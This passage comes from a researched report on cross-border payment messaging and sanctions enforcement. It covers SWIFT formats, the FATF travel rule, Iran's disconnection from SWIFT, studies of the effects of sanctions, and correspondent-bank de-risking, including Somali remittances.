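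SWIFT could check that a field contained text, but not that the text was true. In 2001 an HSBC employee suggested to an Iranian bank that it enter "One of our Clients" in place of the payer's name. HSBC never took on that business, but the phrase would have satisfied a rule against blank fields. In *Transparency and Compliance for U.S. Banking Organizations Conducting Cross-Border Funds Transfers* (2009), the federal agencies that then supervised American banks and credit unions (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC, OTS and NCUA) told correspondents to look for obviously meaningless entries, but did not require them to verify that plausible entries were accurate.

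The old MT 202 also remained in use for transfers between banks with no underlying customer payment. A bank could still wrongly use it when there was one, and the correspondent could not necessarily tell from a single message. The five agencies therefore told correspondents judging a foreign bank's risk to consider whether it used the new format when it should.

### The rule that names travel with the money

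The MT 202 COV gave banks fields for the names, but the duty to send them comes from national laws, which largely follow a standard of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The standard, often called the travel rule, began as Special Recommendation VII, on wire transfers, and became Recommendation 16 in 2012. It requires the payer's bank to verify the payer's identity and send the payer's details with the transfer, and it requires the banks in between to pass those details on.

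In June 2025 the FATF revised the recommendation. For cross-border payments above 1,000 dollars or euros between individuals, the message must carry a name, an address and a date of birth (FATF, 2025). Under the earlier standard, a country could let banks give a date and place of birth, or an identity number, instead of an address. The change should help a filter distinguish two people with the same name. If the listed Ahmed Hassan was born in 1961 and the payer in 1994, the bank can dismiss the match without asking anyone for more information.

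The benefit is smaller for the person who receives the money. The FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation* explains that the payee's address needs only a town and country, and that no date of birth is needed. This is presumably because the sending bank knows only what its customer tells it about the payee. However, the payee's bank must have a way to detect payments going to the wrong recipient, such as comparing the name in the message with the name on the account. The FATF introduced this check mainly to combat fraud, but it also makes using a false payee name riskier.

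The revision keeps lighter rules for card purchases. The card number must accompany the payment, but the names and locations of the two financial institutions need only be available on request.

Countries have until the end of 2030 to put the changes into effect. FATF (2026) published the draft guidance on 24 June and took comments until 21 August. The guidance will not be binding, so the quality of the data will depend on national laws and on how strictly supervisors enforce them.

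### Structured messages and false alarms

Even a complete and truthful message can be hard for a computer to interpret. An MT103 often held the payer's name and address as a few lines of free text. ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages, puts the street, town and country in separate labelled fields. It also has fields for further parties, such as a person on whose behalf the customer is paying. SWIFT carried both the old and the new payment messages from March 2023 until November 2025.

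A filter that searches a block of text for Cuban place names will stop a customer's payment if the customer lives on Havana Street in Denver. If the street has its own field, the bank can set the filter to look for those names only in the town and country fields. The gain depends on how banks fill in the fields, since a bank can copy an old free-text address into a new message. SWIFT set November 2026 as the date to stop accepting addresses without any structure.

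False alarms are a problem mainly because sanctioned parties are rare. Suppose that 10 payments in a million involve a listed party, and that a filter catches all 10 but also flags one in every hundred of the others. It will produce about 10,000 false alarms, so 99.9 per cent of its alarms will be wrong. If better data cut the false-alarm rate to one in a thousand, employees would still have to dismiss 100 alarms for each real match.

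Good public measurements of false alarm rates are scarce. The HSBC case gives an idea of the workload, though its figures cover alerts about suspicious transfers, not sanctions matches. In 2008 the bank's American subsidiary had four employees to review 13,000 to 15,000 alerts a month. Assuming 21 eight-hour working days a month, each had about three minutes per alert. By 2012 the bank had about 430 people doing this work.

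HSBC would have generated more alerts in 2008 if it had monitored more of its traffic. It had set its software to skip most transfers by customers in countries it rated standard or medium risk, and Mexico was in the lowest category until 2009. More than $670 billion in transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate went unmonitored, and at least $881 million in drug money passed through the American bank undetected. The Justice Department attributed the thin staffing to cost-cutting. Whatever its motive, the bank had the messages and chose not to examine them, so changing the message format could not have solved the problem.

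In its draft guidance, the FATF predicts that structured data will reduce errors, delays and manual work. That is plausible, but more fields also give a filter more text to match, so a bank that screens every new field with its old settings could get more false alarms.

### What SWIFT requires of its members

In February 2016 intruders broke into the systems of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and used its SWIFT connection to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders totaling nearly $1 billion. The New York Fed carried out five of them, and $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. The intruders sent validly formatted messages from a genuine member's connection, without breaking into SWIFT's central network, so mandatory fields offered no protection.

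A false alarm helped to limit the loss. According to press reports, some of the orders contained the address of a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and the filter in New York matched "Jupiter" to a sanctioned shipping company. Structured addresses would have prevented the false match, and more of the money might then have gone through.

SWIFT responded with the Customer Security Programme, a set of security rules for every institution on its network. For example, members must separate the computers they use for SWIFT from the rest of their office network and require more than a password to log in. The first version, in 2017, had 16 mandatory controls and 11 advisory ones. The 2025 version had 25 mandatory controls and 7 advisory ones.

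Each member must attest once a year whether it complies. Other members can ask to see the attestation before deciding how far to trust that member's payment orders, and SWIFT can report a member to its supervisors if it fails to attest or comply. A bank with poor security therefore risks losing correspondents even if SWIFT does not disconnect it. By the first deadline, at the end of 2017, 89 per cent of customers had attested.

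An attestation is weaker evidence than an inspection. At first, members assessed themselves. SWIFT has required an independent assessment since 2021, but a member's own audit or risk department may carry it out. Members also decide which counterparties may see their answers.

The controls mostly target intruders and do less against dishonest staff. In early 2018 Punjab National Bank in India disclosed that employees at a Mumbai branch had sent other banks fraudulent loan guarantees in authentic SWIFT messages, without recording the guarantees in the bank's own accounts. It put the fraudulent transactions at about $1.8 billion.

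### A format and a network

SWIFT can impose such conditions because it runs a network. Cipriani and colleagues point out that it provides two services, a secure network for messages and the standards in which banks write them. The standards can be used without the network. Anyone may write messages in ISO 20022, and Fedwire and CIPS, China's system for cross-border renminbi payments, also use it. A standard can define a field for the payer's name, but somebody has to refuse messages in which that field is empty.

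SWIFT checks for empty fields for every member of its network at once. For systems without such a check, the Basel Committee expected correspondent banks to look for empty fields themselves and decide whether to decline the payment, obtain the missing information or report it to the authorities. It also told banks to write transparency standards into their contracts with foreign banks, unless a messaging system or local law already imposed them. Contracts can achieve much the same result, but thousands of pairs of banks have to negotiate and enforce them. Like ISO, which publishes the ISO 20022 standard, an organisation that publishes an agent protocol cannot make users follow its rules or fix security flaws in their own software unless it also runs a service they need.

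A shared format also makes a network easier to leave. A bank that already produces ISO 20022 messages has less to rebuild if it joins a rival system, although the rival still needs enough members to be useful. The condition that alternatives be costly therefore depends much more on SWIFT's membership than on the format its members use.

Message formats still limit what others can see, which affects who should be held responsible for missing names. Febelfin, the federation of Belgian banks, argued in response to the FATF's consultation that banks should send all the information they have and can transmit, but should not be accountable for data that a messaging standard or payment system cannot carry. The FATF also asked about systems that store the names centrally and put only a reference to them in the message. With such a system, a correspondent bank would have to look up the names before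 it could screen them, and the operator of the store would hold information that governments now seek from SWIFT and the banks.

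## 2010–2018: Iranian banks are cut off, readmitted and cut off again

SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in March 2012 because the European Union had made it illegal to serve them. It readmitted them in 2016 and disconnected them again in November 2018 because the United States threatened it with sanctions. Since 2010, foreign banks that did certain business with Iran had also risked losing their New York accounts under an American law. These measures overlapped with each other and with an oil embargo, so the effect of exclusion from SWIFT is hard to measure.

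### The 2010 law on correspondent accounts

The fines on European banks concerned payments that had passed through New York. The *Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010* also covered business that did not pass through the United States. Section 104 required the Treasury to bar or restrict the American correspondent accounts of any foreign bank that knowingly did certain kinds of business, such as helping Iran's weapons programmes or handling significant transactions for the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces with large commercial interests. The act's definition of "knowingly" included cases where a bank should have known what it was doing, so a bank could not protect itself by asking few questions. The Treasury put the section into effect that August with OFAC's *Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2010).

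In October 2011 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, issued a further rule under which it can require American banks to ask foreign banks that have accounts with them whether those banks hold accounts for Iranian-linked banks, and to report the answers. The Treasury could therefore use correspondent accounts to learn about relationships between banks in, say, Dubai and Tehran.

The Treasury seldom had to carry out the threat. In July 2012 it cut off two banks, Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq and the Bank of Kunlun in China. Kunlun, which belonged to a Chinese state oil company, had little dollar business to lose and went on handling Iranian payments for years.

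### How the EU made exclusion a sanction

Iranian banks could still send messages over SWIFT. In 2010, 19 of them used the network, as did another 25 institutions. In January 2012, United Against Nuclear Iran, an American advocacy group led by former diplomats, wrote to SWIFT that Iran was using the network to finance nuclear weapons and terrorism. Farrell and Newman report that on 2 February the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the US government impose sanctions on SWIFT itself. This was only a committee vote, although Cipriani and colleagues describe it as an act that the United States passed that month. Congress did not enact such a power until August.

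SWIFT announced that it would cut off the designated banks once it had clarity from the EU. On 15 March, *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) prohibited the supply of "specialised financial messaging services" to people and entities whose assets the EU had frozen. The decision does not name SWIFT, but SWIFT was the obvious target. On 17 March, SWIFT disconnected the listed banks, including Iran's central bank. Its chief executive called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step for SWIFT". On 23 March, *Council Regulation (EU) No 267/2012* (2012), which applies directly to companies, included the same ban, again without naming SWIFT.

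SWIFT now had the kind of legal order it had lacked in the case of Myanmar. The order came from the EU, which had authority over SWIFT as a Belgian company, but American pressure helped to produce it. Farrell and Newman argue that the EU was too divided to act without that pressure, and that the United States would have struggled against united European opposition.

### Reconnection in 2016

Under the July 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In January 2016 the EU took most of the Iranian banks off its lists, and SWIFT soon reconnected them. The messaging ban stayed in the regulation for anyone still listed, so the EU could exclude a bank again by relisting it.

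Oil exports recovered within the year, but most large European banks stayed away. American banks still could not handle Iranian payments, so a European exporter could not receive dollars through New York. The Revolutionary Guards remained under US sanctions, and a foreign bank that dealt with one of their companies could still lose its American accounts. Banks often found it hard to establish who owned an Iranian firm. They also remembered the fines and knew that a later president might restore the old sanctions.

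In May 2016 the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, met European bankers to assure them that they could do legitimate business with Iran. Stuart Levey, who had run the Treasury's campaign against North Korea's banking ties, was by then HSBC's chief legal officer. He replied in The Wall Street Journal that HSBC had no intention of doing new business involving Iran, and complained that the US government was urging foreign banks to do what it still forbade American banks to do.

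Once Iranian banks were reconnected, a bank in Tehran could use SWIFT to pay a machine builder in Lyon, provided the builder's bank was willing to accept the money. By accepting it, that bank still risked its dollar accounts.

### The second disconnection

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement. The United States gave SWIFT six months to disconnect the Iranian banks on which it was reimposing sanctions, and threatened to sanction SWIFT if it did not. The EU had stayed in the agreement, and its regulation did not require SWIFT to cut off these banks. In August the EU updated a law to forbid European companies from complying with the reimposed American sanctions.

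Shortly before the deadline, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, set out how Washington could put pressure on SWIFT. It could impose sanctions on SWIFT itself, cut off a bank represented on SWIFT's board, such as BNP Paribas, or freeze the American assets of individual directors and bar them from the country. The think tank advised against all of these. It thought sanctions already deterred almost all banks from dealing with the designated Iranian ones, so disconnecting them would add little pressure on Iran. It also warned that coercion could damage European cooperation on searching SWIFT's messages for terrorist financing. The United States could therefore put the panopticon effect at risk by using the chokepoint effect against its allies' wishes.

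SWIFT disconnected the banks in November, citing the "stability and integrity" of the global financial system. It may have given this reason because openly complying with US sanctions could have breached European law.

In Farrell and Newman's theory, American power over SWIFT depended on European agreement, but in 2018 the United States got SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks without that agreement. The United States could not give SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, a binding order to drop a customer, but it could threaten SWIFT, its directors and the banks that owned it. European governments protested but did not enforce their own law against SWIFT, so the episode does not show what SWIFT would have done if both sides had been equally determined.

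European and American law have since realigned. According to Sanctio's overview of *Council Regulation (EU) No 267/2012*, the EU reactivated measures on 29 September 2025 that it had suspended under the nuclear agreement. It also refroze the assets of Iran's central bank and main commercial banks, which brings them back under the messaging ban.

### INSTEX

France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX) in January 2019 to keep some trade with Iran going without SWIFT. It was a clearing house designed so that little or no money would have to cross the Iranian border.

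Suppose a German company sells medical equipment for one million euros to a hospital in Tehran, and an Iranian farm sells pistachios for the same amount to a French importer. Through INSTEX, the French importer would pay the German company. A partner institution in Iran would arrange for the hospital to pay the farm in rials. A payment between Europe and Iran would be necessary only if one side sold more than the other.

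In March 2020, INSTEX handled its first transaction, a delivery of medical goods during the COVID-19 pandemic. Cipriani and colleagues found it largely unused, and its shareholders decided to close it in March 2023, blaming Iranian obstruction. The design was also weak because, without oil exports, Iran sold Europe too little to balance what it wanted to buy. INSTEX also could not protect a European company with American customers from secondary sanctions.

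### What German data show

No published study seems to isolate the effect of the SWIFT ban. Some of the best evidence on financial sanctions in general comes from confidential records at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Besedeš, Goldbach and Nitsch (2016), in *You're Banned! The Effect of Sanctions on German Cross-Border Financial Flows*, used monthly data on German capital flows from 2005 to 2014, when Germany imposed EU or UN sanctions on 20 countries. They compared the change in flows with a country after sanctions began with the change in flows with other countries over the same months. In simplified form, they estimated:

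log(flow) = country effect + month effect + β × sanctions

Here "sanctions" is 1 if the country is under sanctions that month and 0 otherwise. The country effect allows for the fact that Germany does more business with Switzerland than with Eritrea, and the month effect allows for shocks that hit all countries, such as a financial crisis. The estimate of β was about −0.7. Since e^−0.7 is roughly 0.5, flows fell by about half. By the same calculation, they fell by about 29 per cent where the sanctions were only financial and by about 61 per cent where they came with export bans or other restrictions.

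The study dates sanctions on Iran from April 2011, when the EU imposed them over human rights. Its "after" period therefore began eleven months before SWIFT disconnected any Iranian banks, and its "before" period already included sanctions because the UN had been listing Iranian entities since 2006. The data also leave out payments for imports and exports of goods, the payments an oil exporter depends on most.

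The study also looked for evasion. After sanctions by the EU alone, German firms that had done business with the target increased their transactions with its five largest trading partners by about 26 per cent, and with other countries by about 16 per cent. After UN sanctions, transactions with both groups fell. This suggests that some of the money reached the target through its trading partners, although the data do not show where the money went after it reached them. The 2016 draft called EU-only sanctions "possibly partly evaded", but the published version (2017) drops the qualification.

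*Smart or smash?* (Besedeš, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2022) extended the data to 29 countries and the years 2001 to 2020. Trade in goods fell by 25 per cent and trade in services by 33 per cent. The fall in goods trade came entirely from the 13 cases in which export restrictions accompanied the financial sanctions. Freezing the assets of named people and firms therefore seems to have little effect on most ordinary trade in goods. But cutting off a country's main banks is much harsher than the typical measure in this sample, so the result may not hold for Iran.

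Banks may also move business to places where the rules are looser. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) tracks German banks and their foreign branches and subsidiaries through 11 sanctions episodes between 2002 and 2015. After sanctions began, banks in Germany cut their loans and other assets in the target country by 38 per cent. Their branches and subsidiaries abroad showed no clear change on average, but those in countries outside the Financial Action Task Force increased their positions by 66 per cent. The sums were small. At the end of 2015, the offices outside the task force held 2.6 per cent of all the foreign offices' positions in sanctioned countries. Much of this business may have been legal, since most customers in a sanctioned country are not on any sanctions list. The published version (Efing, Goldbach and colleagues, 2023) finds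 that foreign offices in general increased their lending, in some cases because their host countries had not imposed the sanctions.

### Why the SWIFT ban is hard to isolate

| Date | Measure against Iran |
|---|---|
| July 2010 | US law threatens the correspondent accounts of foreign banks |
| December 2011 | US law extends the threat to banks that deal with Iran's central bank, with exemptions for countries that buy less Iranian oil |
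| January 2012 | EU agrees on an oil embargo and freezes the central bank's assets |
| March 2012 | SWIFT disconnects the listed banks |
| July 2012 | EU oil embargo takes full effect, including a ban on insuring Iranian oil cargoes |
| February 2013 | US rule confines Iran's oil income to accounts in the buyers' countries |

By the US Energy Information Administration's estimates, Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5 million in 2012, and its economy shrank. Suppose a Greek refinery made its last payment to Iran in June 2012. Any one of several obstacles would have ended the payments: the embargo had made further purchases illegal, insurers could no longer cover the cargo, and the refinery's bank could not pay Iran's central bank or send it a SWIFT message.

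Comparing Iranian banks with one another does not separate the effect of the messaging ban from that of the asset freeze, because the EU applied both to the same banks. European banks were already barred from most business with the listed banks, so the messaging ban changed little for them. The Council's regulation also required them to notify the authorities of larger transfers to and from other Iranian parties, or to get permission first. The ban should have made more difference to banks in countries such as India and Turkey, which could still lawfully deal with some of the listed banks but could no longer exchange SWIFT messages with them. But the American threat to correspondent accounts was aimed at these same banks.

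### Whether exclusion brought Iran to negotiate

In *'SWIFT' Warfare* (2015), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington advocacy group that campaigned for tougher sanctions on Iran, called financial sanctions the "key driver" of the wider sanctions system. It presented Iran's expulsion from SWIFT as a model of the new economic warfare and described Iran as the first country to be expelled, although the ban covered only listed banks.

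Farrell and Newman offer better evidence for a political effect. They report that removal of the SWIFT ban became a key bargaining point in the nuclear talks and that Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, treated it as a top priority. But the Zarif remark they quote is about sanctions in general, and a government may want a measure lifted even if that measure wasn't what led it to negotiate. Iran had also lost much of its oil income, and in 2013 it elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to negotiate for sanctions relief. Iran kept adding uranium-enriching centrifuges until the interim deal of November 2013.

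The Atlantic Council took the opposite view of the 2018 cutoff, that exclusion from SWIFT adds little once banks fear for their dollar accounts. Events after 2016 support this, since Iranian banks regained access to SWIFT but not most of their large correspondents. Access was therefore not enough to restore business, but losing it may still have done harm in 2012, when some banks outside Europe were still willing to deal with Iran.

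The threat to correspondent accounts probably had more effect than the SWIFT ban, which made the remaining business slower and more expensive. In 2012 Iran used lira from its gas sales to Turkey to buy gold, which traders carried out of the country as a cumbersome substitute for a bank transfer. The gold trade does not show what effect the SWIFT ban had on its own, because a shortage of willing correspondents could have had the same result.

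## 2011–2026: banks close accounts for whole countries and customer groups

Between 2011 and 2022, correspondent banks ended about a quarter of their relationships with banks abroad, even though cross-border payments grew. Some of these closures were ordinary business decisions. Others were de-risking, in which a bank closes accounts for whole countries or customer groups instead of judging each customer. Banks were reacting to the cost of checking customers and to the large fines of those years, though sanctions laws seldom required them to de-risk. Many of the customers they dropped had done nothing wrong.

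### Why closing a lawful customer's account can pay

Suppose a bank in New York holds dollar accounts for a small bank on a Pacific island and for another bank with ten times as much traffic. The table gives invented figures, in dollars, for what each account earns in a year.

| | Small respondent | Larger respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Fees, at 10 dollars each | 40,000 | 400,000 |
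| Cost of running the account | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Cost of extra checks | −25,000 | −25,000 |
| Expected fine | −10,000 | −100,000 |
| Result | −5,000 | 265,000 |

The expected fine is based on an assumed penalty of 500 million dollars and an assumed 1 in 50,000 chance each year that the small respondent's traffic leads to one (500,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 10,000). For the larger respondent, the assumed chance is ten times as high. The correspondent therefore loses 5,000 dollars a year on the island bank, even if 3,999 of its 4,000 payments are lawful.

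The larger account carries more risk but remains profitable because the checks cost the same for both accounts. In practice, checks can make up a larger share of an account's cost than they do in the table. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) cites a British bank for which enhanced checks added £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of a correspondent account that typically cost no more than £2,400 to maintain.

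The correspondent could charge the island bank another 1.25 dollars per payment and break even. But few managers would risk a 500-million-dollar fine just to break even, especially since the 1 in 50,000 chance of one is a guess. The calculation also leaves out the island's residents, who are not the correspondent's customers. Closing the account saves the correspondent 5,000 dollars, but an exporter who can no longer receive payments from abroad may lose far more.

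### How far correspondents withdrew

The main measure is the number of active correspondents, which researchers count from SWIFT messages. For each pair of countries, they count the banks in the second country that receive payment messages from banks in the first. If Kenyan banks send messages to three banks in the United States and two in Britain, Kenya has five active correspondents. A bank that serves several countries is counted once for each, so the total is the number of relationships rather than the number of distinct banks.

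*On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) found that the number of active correspondents fell by 20 per cent between 2011 and 2018, and the number of country pairs with payment traffic fell from 10,800 to 9,800. With data to 2019, *New correspondent banking data*, by the central banks' committee CPMI, put the fall in correspondents at 22 per cent and the fall in country pairs at about 12 per cent. WOCCU, the world association of credit unions, reported the committee's figure for 2020 as about 25 per cent.

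The decline then seems to have slowed. Trade Treasury Payments, a trade publication, also puts the loss at about a quarter for the longer period from 2011 to 2022, and reports slower contraction through 2024 and 2025. Recent global figures are hard to find. *Cross-border payments* (Smets, 2025), an October speech for the Bank for International Settlements, still charted the retreat only up to 2022.

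By the end of 2017, the number of active correspondents had fallen by 23 per cent for dollar payments and by 15.5 per cent overall, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Basel* (2018). Small island states and dependent territories had lost 41 per cent of their correspondents by 2019, compared with 23 per cent for advanced economies. The remaining correspondents carried more traffic, so de-risking concentrated the network and in that respect made it a better chokepoint.

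Few countries lost access altogether. Rice and von Peter used data on banks' deposits with each other to trace possible payment routes between nearly 46,000 pairs of countries. At least 14 per cent of the pairs had a direct link, another 74 per cent could route payments through one other country, and 6 per cent needed two. Eight destinations could not receive money by any of these routes, and four Pacific islands could not send it either. A route that appears in the data may still be impractical, and every additional bank adds a fee and repeats the checks.

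It is less clear that de-risking made payments more expensive. The average cost of sending 200 dollars abroad was still 6.5 per cent in early 2025, but costs had been falling, including in most countries that lost correspondents. They generally fell less where more correspondents left. The World Bank surveyed eight emerging economies and found little effect on the economy as a whole, because local banks and transfer companies managed with fewer, more expensive correspondent relationships. The International Monetary Fund was more worried about small Pacific states, where it found the remittance system fragile.

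### Payments to countries on a watch list

Three times a year, the FATF updates a public list, often called the grey list, of countries with weak controls on money laundering. It added more than fifty countries between 2010 and 2015. For most of them, the FATF asked other governments only to consider its information about the country's weaknesses.

Collin and colleagues tested whether a listing reduces payments, using monthly counts of MT103 messages (the format for customers' transfers) to and from more than 200 countries between 2004 and 2014. Like Besedeš and colleagues in their study of German capital flows, they compared changes in the affected countries with changes elsewhere over the same months. Some versions of the test also allowed for each country's own trend.

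Across these versions, listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments. The number they sent showed no consistent change.

The researchers had registered in advance a prediction that payments would fall in both directions, as they should have if a listing mainly caused a country to lose its correspondents. A fall only in payments received suggests that banks abroad refused certain transfers into listed countries, such as remittances, or discouraged customers from making them.

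Banks may have been right to stop some of the missing payments. But the fall was similar whether the FATF had only asked governments to consider its information or had issued the stronger warning that leads regulators to call for extra checks, so closer scrutiny of individual payments is less likely to explain the whole fall.

The data measure the number of messages, not the amount of money, and a payment that passes through a third country appears as two separate links. The FATF does not choose countries at random, so payments to a listed country may have fallen because of other troubles there. Payments did not drop significantly before a listing, which is evidence against this explanation.

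### Exporters whose banks lost a correspondent

A company can lose business when its bank loses a correspondent, even if nobody suspects the company or the bank of wrongdoing. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, studied this in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. They asked 23 banks when they had lost correspondents and located the banks' branches. They compared exporters in towns where a bank had lost a correspondent with exporters in towns where none had yet done so, matching each affected firm with one from the same country and industry that had similar exports, assets and productivity.

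In the year of the loss, firms in affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than their counterparts. After four years the gap was 35.2 points, and the affected firms' workforces were 11.8 per cent smaller. Firms sold more at home, but not enough to make up for the lost exports.

Later versions of the study mainly compare firms whose own bank had lost a correspondent with firms whose bank had not. *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a summary of the study reprinted by IPP Media, reports that the likelihood of exporting fell by 5.2 percentage points initially and by 19.8 points after four years, when export revenue was 57 per cent lower. Small and young firms suffered most. *Broken Relationships*, the forthcoming journal version by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, adds that some firms closed.

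Both versions show substantial harm, but the gap between 35 and 20 points is a reason not to rely on either number. The comparison also assumes that the two groups of firms would otherwise have developed alike. That could be wrong if correspondents left banks that were already in trouble, since those banks' borrowers might have struggled anyway. The analysis adjusts for differences in local banks' capital and lending. One of its two statistical methods showed no difference in export trends before the correspondent left, and the other showed a small one.

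### Somali remittances

Some banks dropped customers by type of business. In 2014 Standard Chartered told thousands of small businesses in the United Arab Emirates that it would close their accounts within a month, according to the South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking*. Companies that send migrants' money home were especially likely to lose their accounts, and those serving Somalia are the best-known case.

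Somalia's banking system collapsed with its government in 1991, so families came to rely on money transfer companies. To send $200 to her mother in Mogadishu, a nurse in Minneapolis might pay an agent of a Somali transfer company, which then tells its Mogadishu office to pay her mother. The company deposits many customers' payments in an American bank, wires them to Dubai in one sum, and settles with its Somali offices from there.

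The American bank saw a lump sum from one company and had to trust that company's records of who sent and received the money. Al-Shabaab, which the United States had designated a terrorist organisation in 2008, controlled part of Somalia. The account earned the bank little in fees and carried a small risk of a very large penalty. Remittances were worth more than a quarter of Somalia's national income.

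In 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, the largest Somali money transfer company, and many other transfer companies that it would close their accounts. Dahabshiil obtained an injunction in the High Court in London that November, and a settlement the following year gave it time to find other arrangements. In 2014 a regulator ordered Merchants Bank of California, which handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia, to improve its controls. The bank closed the transfer companies' accounts in February 2015. Westpac, one of the last big Australian banks to serve such companies, stopped doing so at about the same time. Australia's financial intelligence agency later found that transfers to Somalia and five Asian countries had fallen in 2014 and 2015, and attributed the fall to de-risking.

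Transfer companies kept moving money after banks closed their accounts. Some flew cash to Dubai, which is legal if they declare it. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal policy for Congress, reported on 12 transfer companies serving Somalia and three other fragile countries. All 12 had lost bank accounts or faced restrictions on them, and nine had moved money outside the banking system, for instance by courier. A customs form for cash gives less information than a series of bank records, so by making banks afraid of these companies, governments lost track of some of the payments they most wanted to monitor.

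### Compliance costs or low profits

Regulators and banks have argued over who is to blame. In a 2017 survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, about 40 per cent of banks said they had ended relationships because of a change in business strategy. About a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and about 22 per cent cited compliance or reputation. Regulation looks like a secondary cause on these figures.

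The banks that lost their correspondents gave a different account when Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 of them in 28 economies in 2019. The most common explanation, at 37 per cent, was that the business did not justify the cost of additional checks, and 32 per cent pointed to stricter enforcement of laws on money laundering and terrorist financing. Only 3 per cent cited weaker demand from their customers. Respondents that kept their access paid on average 35 per cent more for it in 2019 than in 2017. These banks knew their correspondents' motives only second-hand and had reason to blame regulators, while the correspondents had reason to present closures as ordinary business decisions.

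The two explanations also overlap. In the invented example, the island bank's account would earn 30,000 dollars a year without the extra checks and the risk of a fine. These make the account unprofitable, so if a correspondent closes it, both profitability and regulation explain the closure. In an earlier World Bank survey of large international banks, more than 60 per cent named the cost of checking customers as a cause of the decline.

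Rice and von Peter found that countries the FATF had repeatedly labelled high-risk lost at least 20 percentage points more of their correspondents than others, while a short stay on the list made little difference. Losses were also larger in countries with more perceived corruption and smaller in faster-growing ones. Mergers between banks did not explain the pattern. In *Clean Money, High Costs?*, Stebunovs (2025) found that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. One would expect this if banks fear penalties more than laundering itself.

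Collin and colleagues expected payments to listed countries to fall most from places with strict rules, but found larger falls from places with weak rules. Banks in those places may have been protecting their own correspondent accounts in New York or London, but the data cannot confirm this. Despite this finding, compliance costs seem to explain much of the pattern of closures, and low profits explain why small respondents had so little protection against closure.

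### Remedies since 2014

Regulators began by telling banks that they had misunderstood the rules. In October 2014 the FATF said that cutting off whole classes of customers without regard to their individual risk did not comply with its standards. A year later, the Financial Stability Board adopted a four-point plan, which according to *Closing the loop* (2020) included measuring the decline, clarifying what regulators expect, helping the countries of affected banks to improve their supervision, and giving correspondents better tools for their checks. In 2016 the US Treasury and bank regulators said that about 95 per cent of the compliance failings they found ended without a penalty.

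Active correspondents nevertheless fell by about 4 per cent in 2017, 3 per cent in 2019 and 4 per cent in 2020. The clarifications may have slowed the decline, but they did not reverse it. They also did little to change how correspondents weighed the risk, because a bank that learns most failings go unpunished must still consider that a single one could cost it 500 million dollars.

In April 2023 the US Treasury published a strategy on de-risking that Congress had requested. The Treasury found that the customers most affected were small money transfer companies, charities working in dangerous places and foreign banks with little correspondent business. It named profitability as the main cause, counting compliance costs as part of profitability. It recommended more consistent bank examinations and closer study of whether banks should give notice before closing an account, but the strategy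 did not oblige any bank to keep a customer.

Higher interest rates, which are unrelated to these efforts, may have slowed the decline. Bankers quoted in GTR's *EBRD takes on de-risking as Russian sanctions bite* in 2023 expected higher rates to revive correspondent banking, because a correspondent earns interest on the balances its respondents keep with it. In the invented example, earning 1 per cent on a balance of 500,000 dollars would cover the correspondent's loss on the island bank.

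The FATF has since changed its rules. In 2023 it told countries to stop applying controls to charities that face little risk of terrorist abuse. In October 2024 it changed the criteria for its watch list to focus on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors. It expected this to halve listings among countries with the least capacity. If a listing reduces a country's incoming payments by 7 to 10 per cent, fewer listings could help poor countries more than any advice to banks. In February 2025 the FATF revised its standards to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. No study yet shows what these changes have achieved.

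Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2025), reviewed ten banks and found that they mostly followed its earlier recommendations on de-risking. But they were rejecting a growing share of companies' account applications, around 11 per cent in 2024. Since 2022, sanctions on Russia have made some banks wary of Russia's neighbours. GTR's *The new iron curtain* reports that banks in Central Asia and Armenia have been hard hit.

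### How much crime the controls catch

The harm from de-risking is harder to justify because the controls seem to stop little crime. In the best-known estimate, published in 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime put the money laundered worldwide in 2009 at about 1.6 trillion dollars. It thought that authorities seized or froze less than 1 per cent of this, probably about 0.2 per cent, or roughly 3 billion dollars. Europol estimated that authorities in the EU froze 2.2 per cent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1 per cent. In 2020 the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that the controls affected less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances worldwide, and that compliance cost more than a hundred times the sums recovered.

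These are all rough estimates, because nobody can observe the total amount of criminal money. But even if the UN's total were twice the true one, the share seized would be 0.4 per cent instead of 0.2, so it is almost certainly small. The amounts seized also include money that the police found without help from banks, so the share due to the controls is smaller still.

Seizures are an incomplete test, however. These figures leave out what a drug dealer loses by being unable to open an account or having to pay a launderer a fifth of the takings. Bank records also help convict people whose money the authorities never recover.

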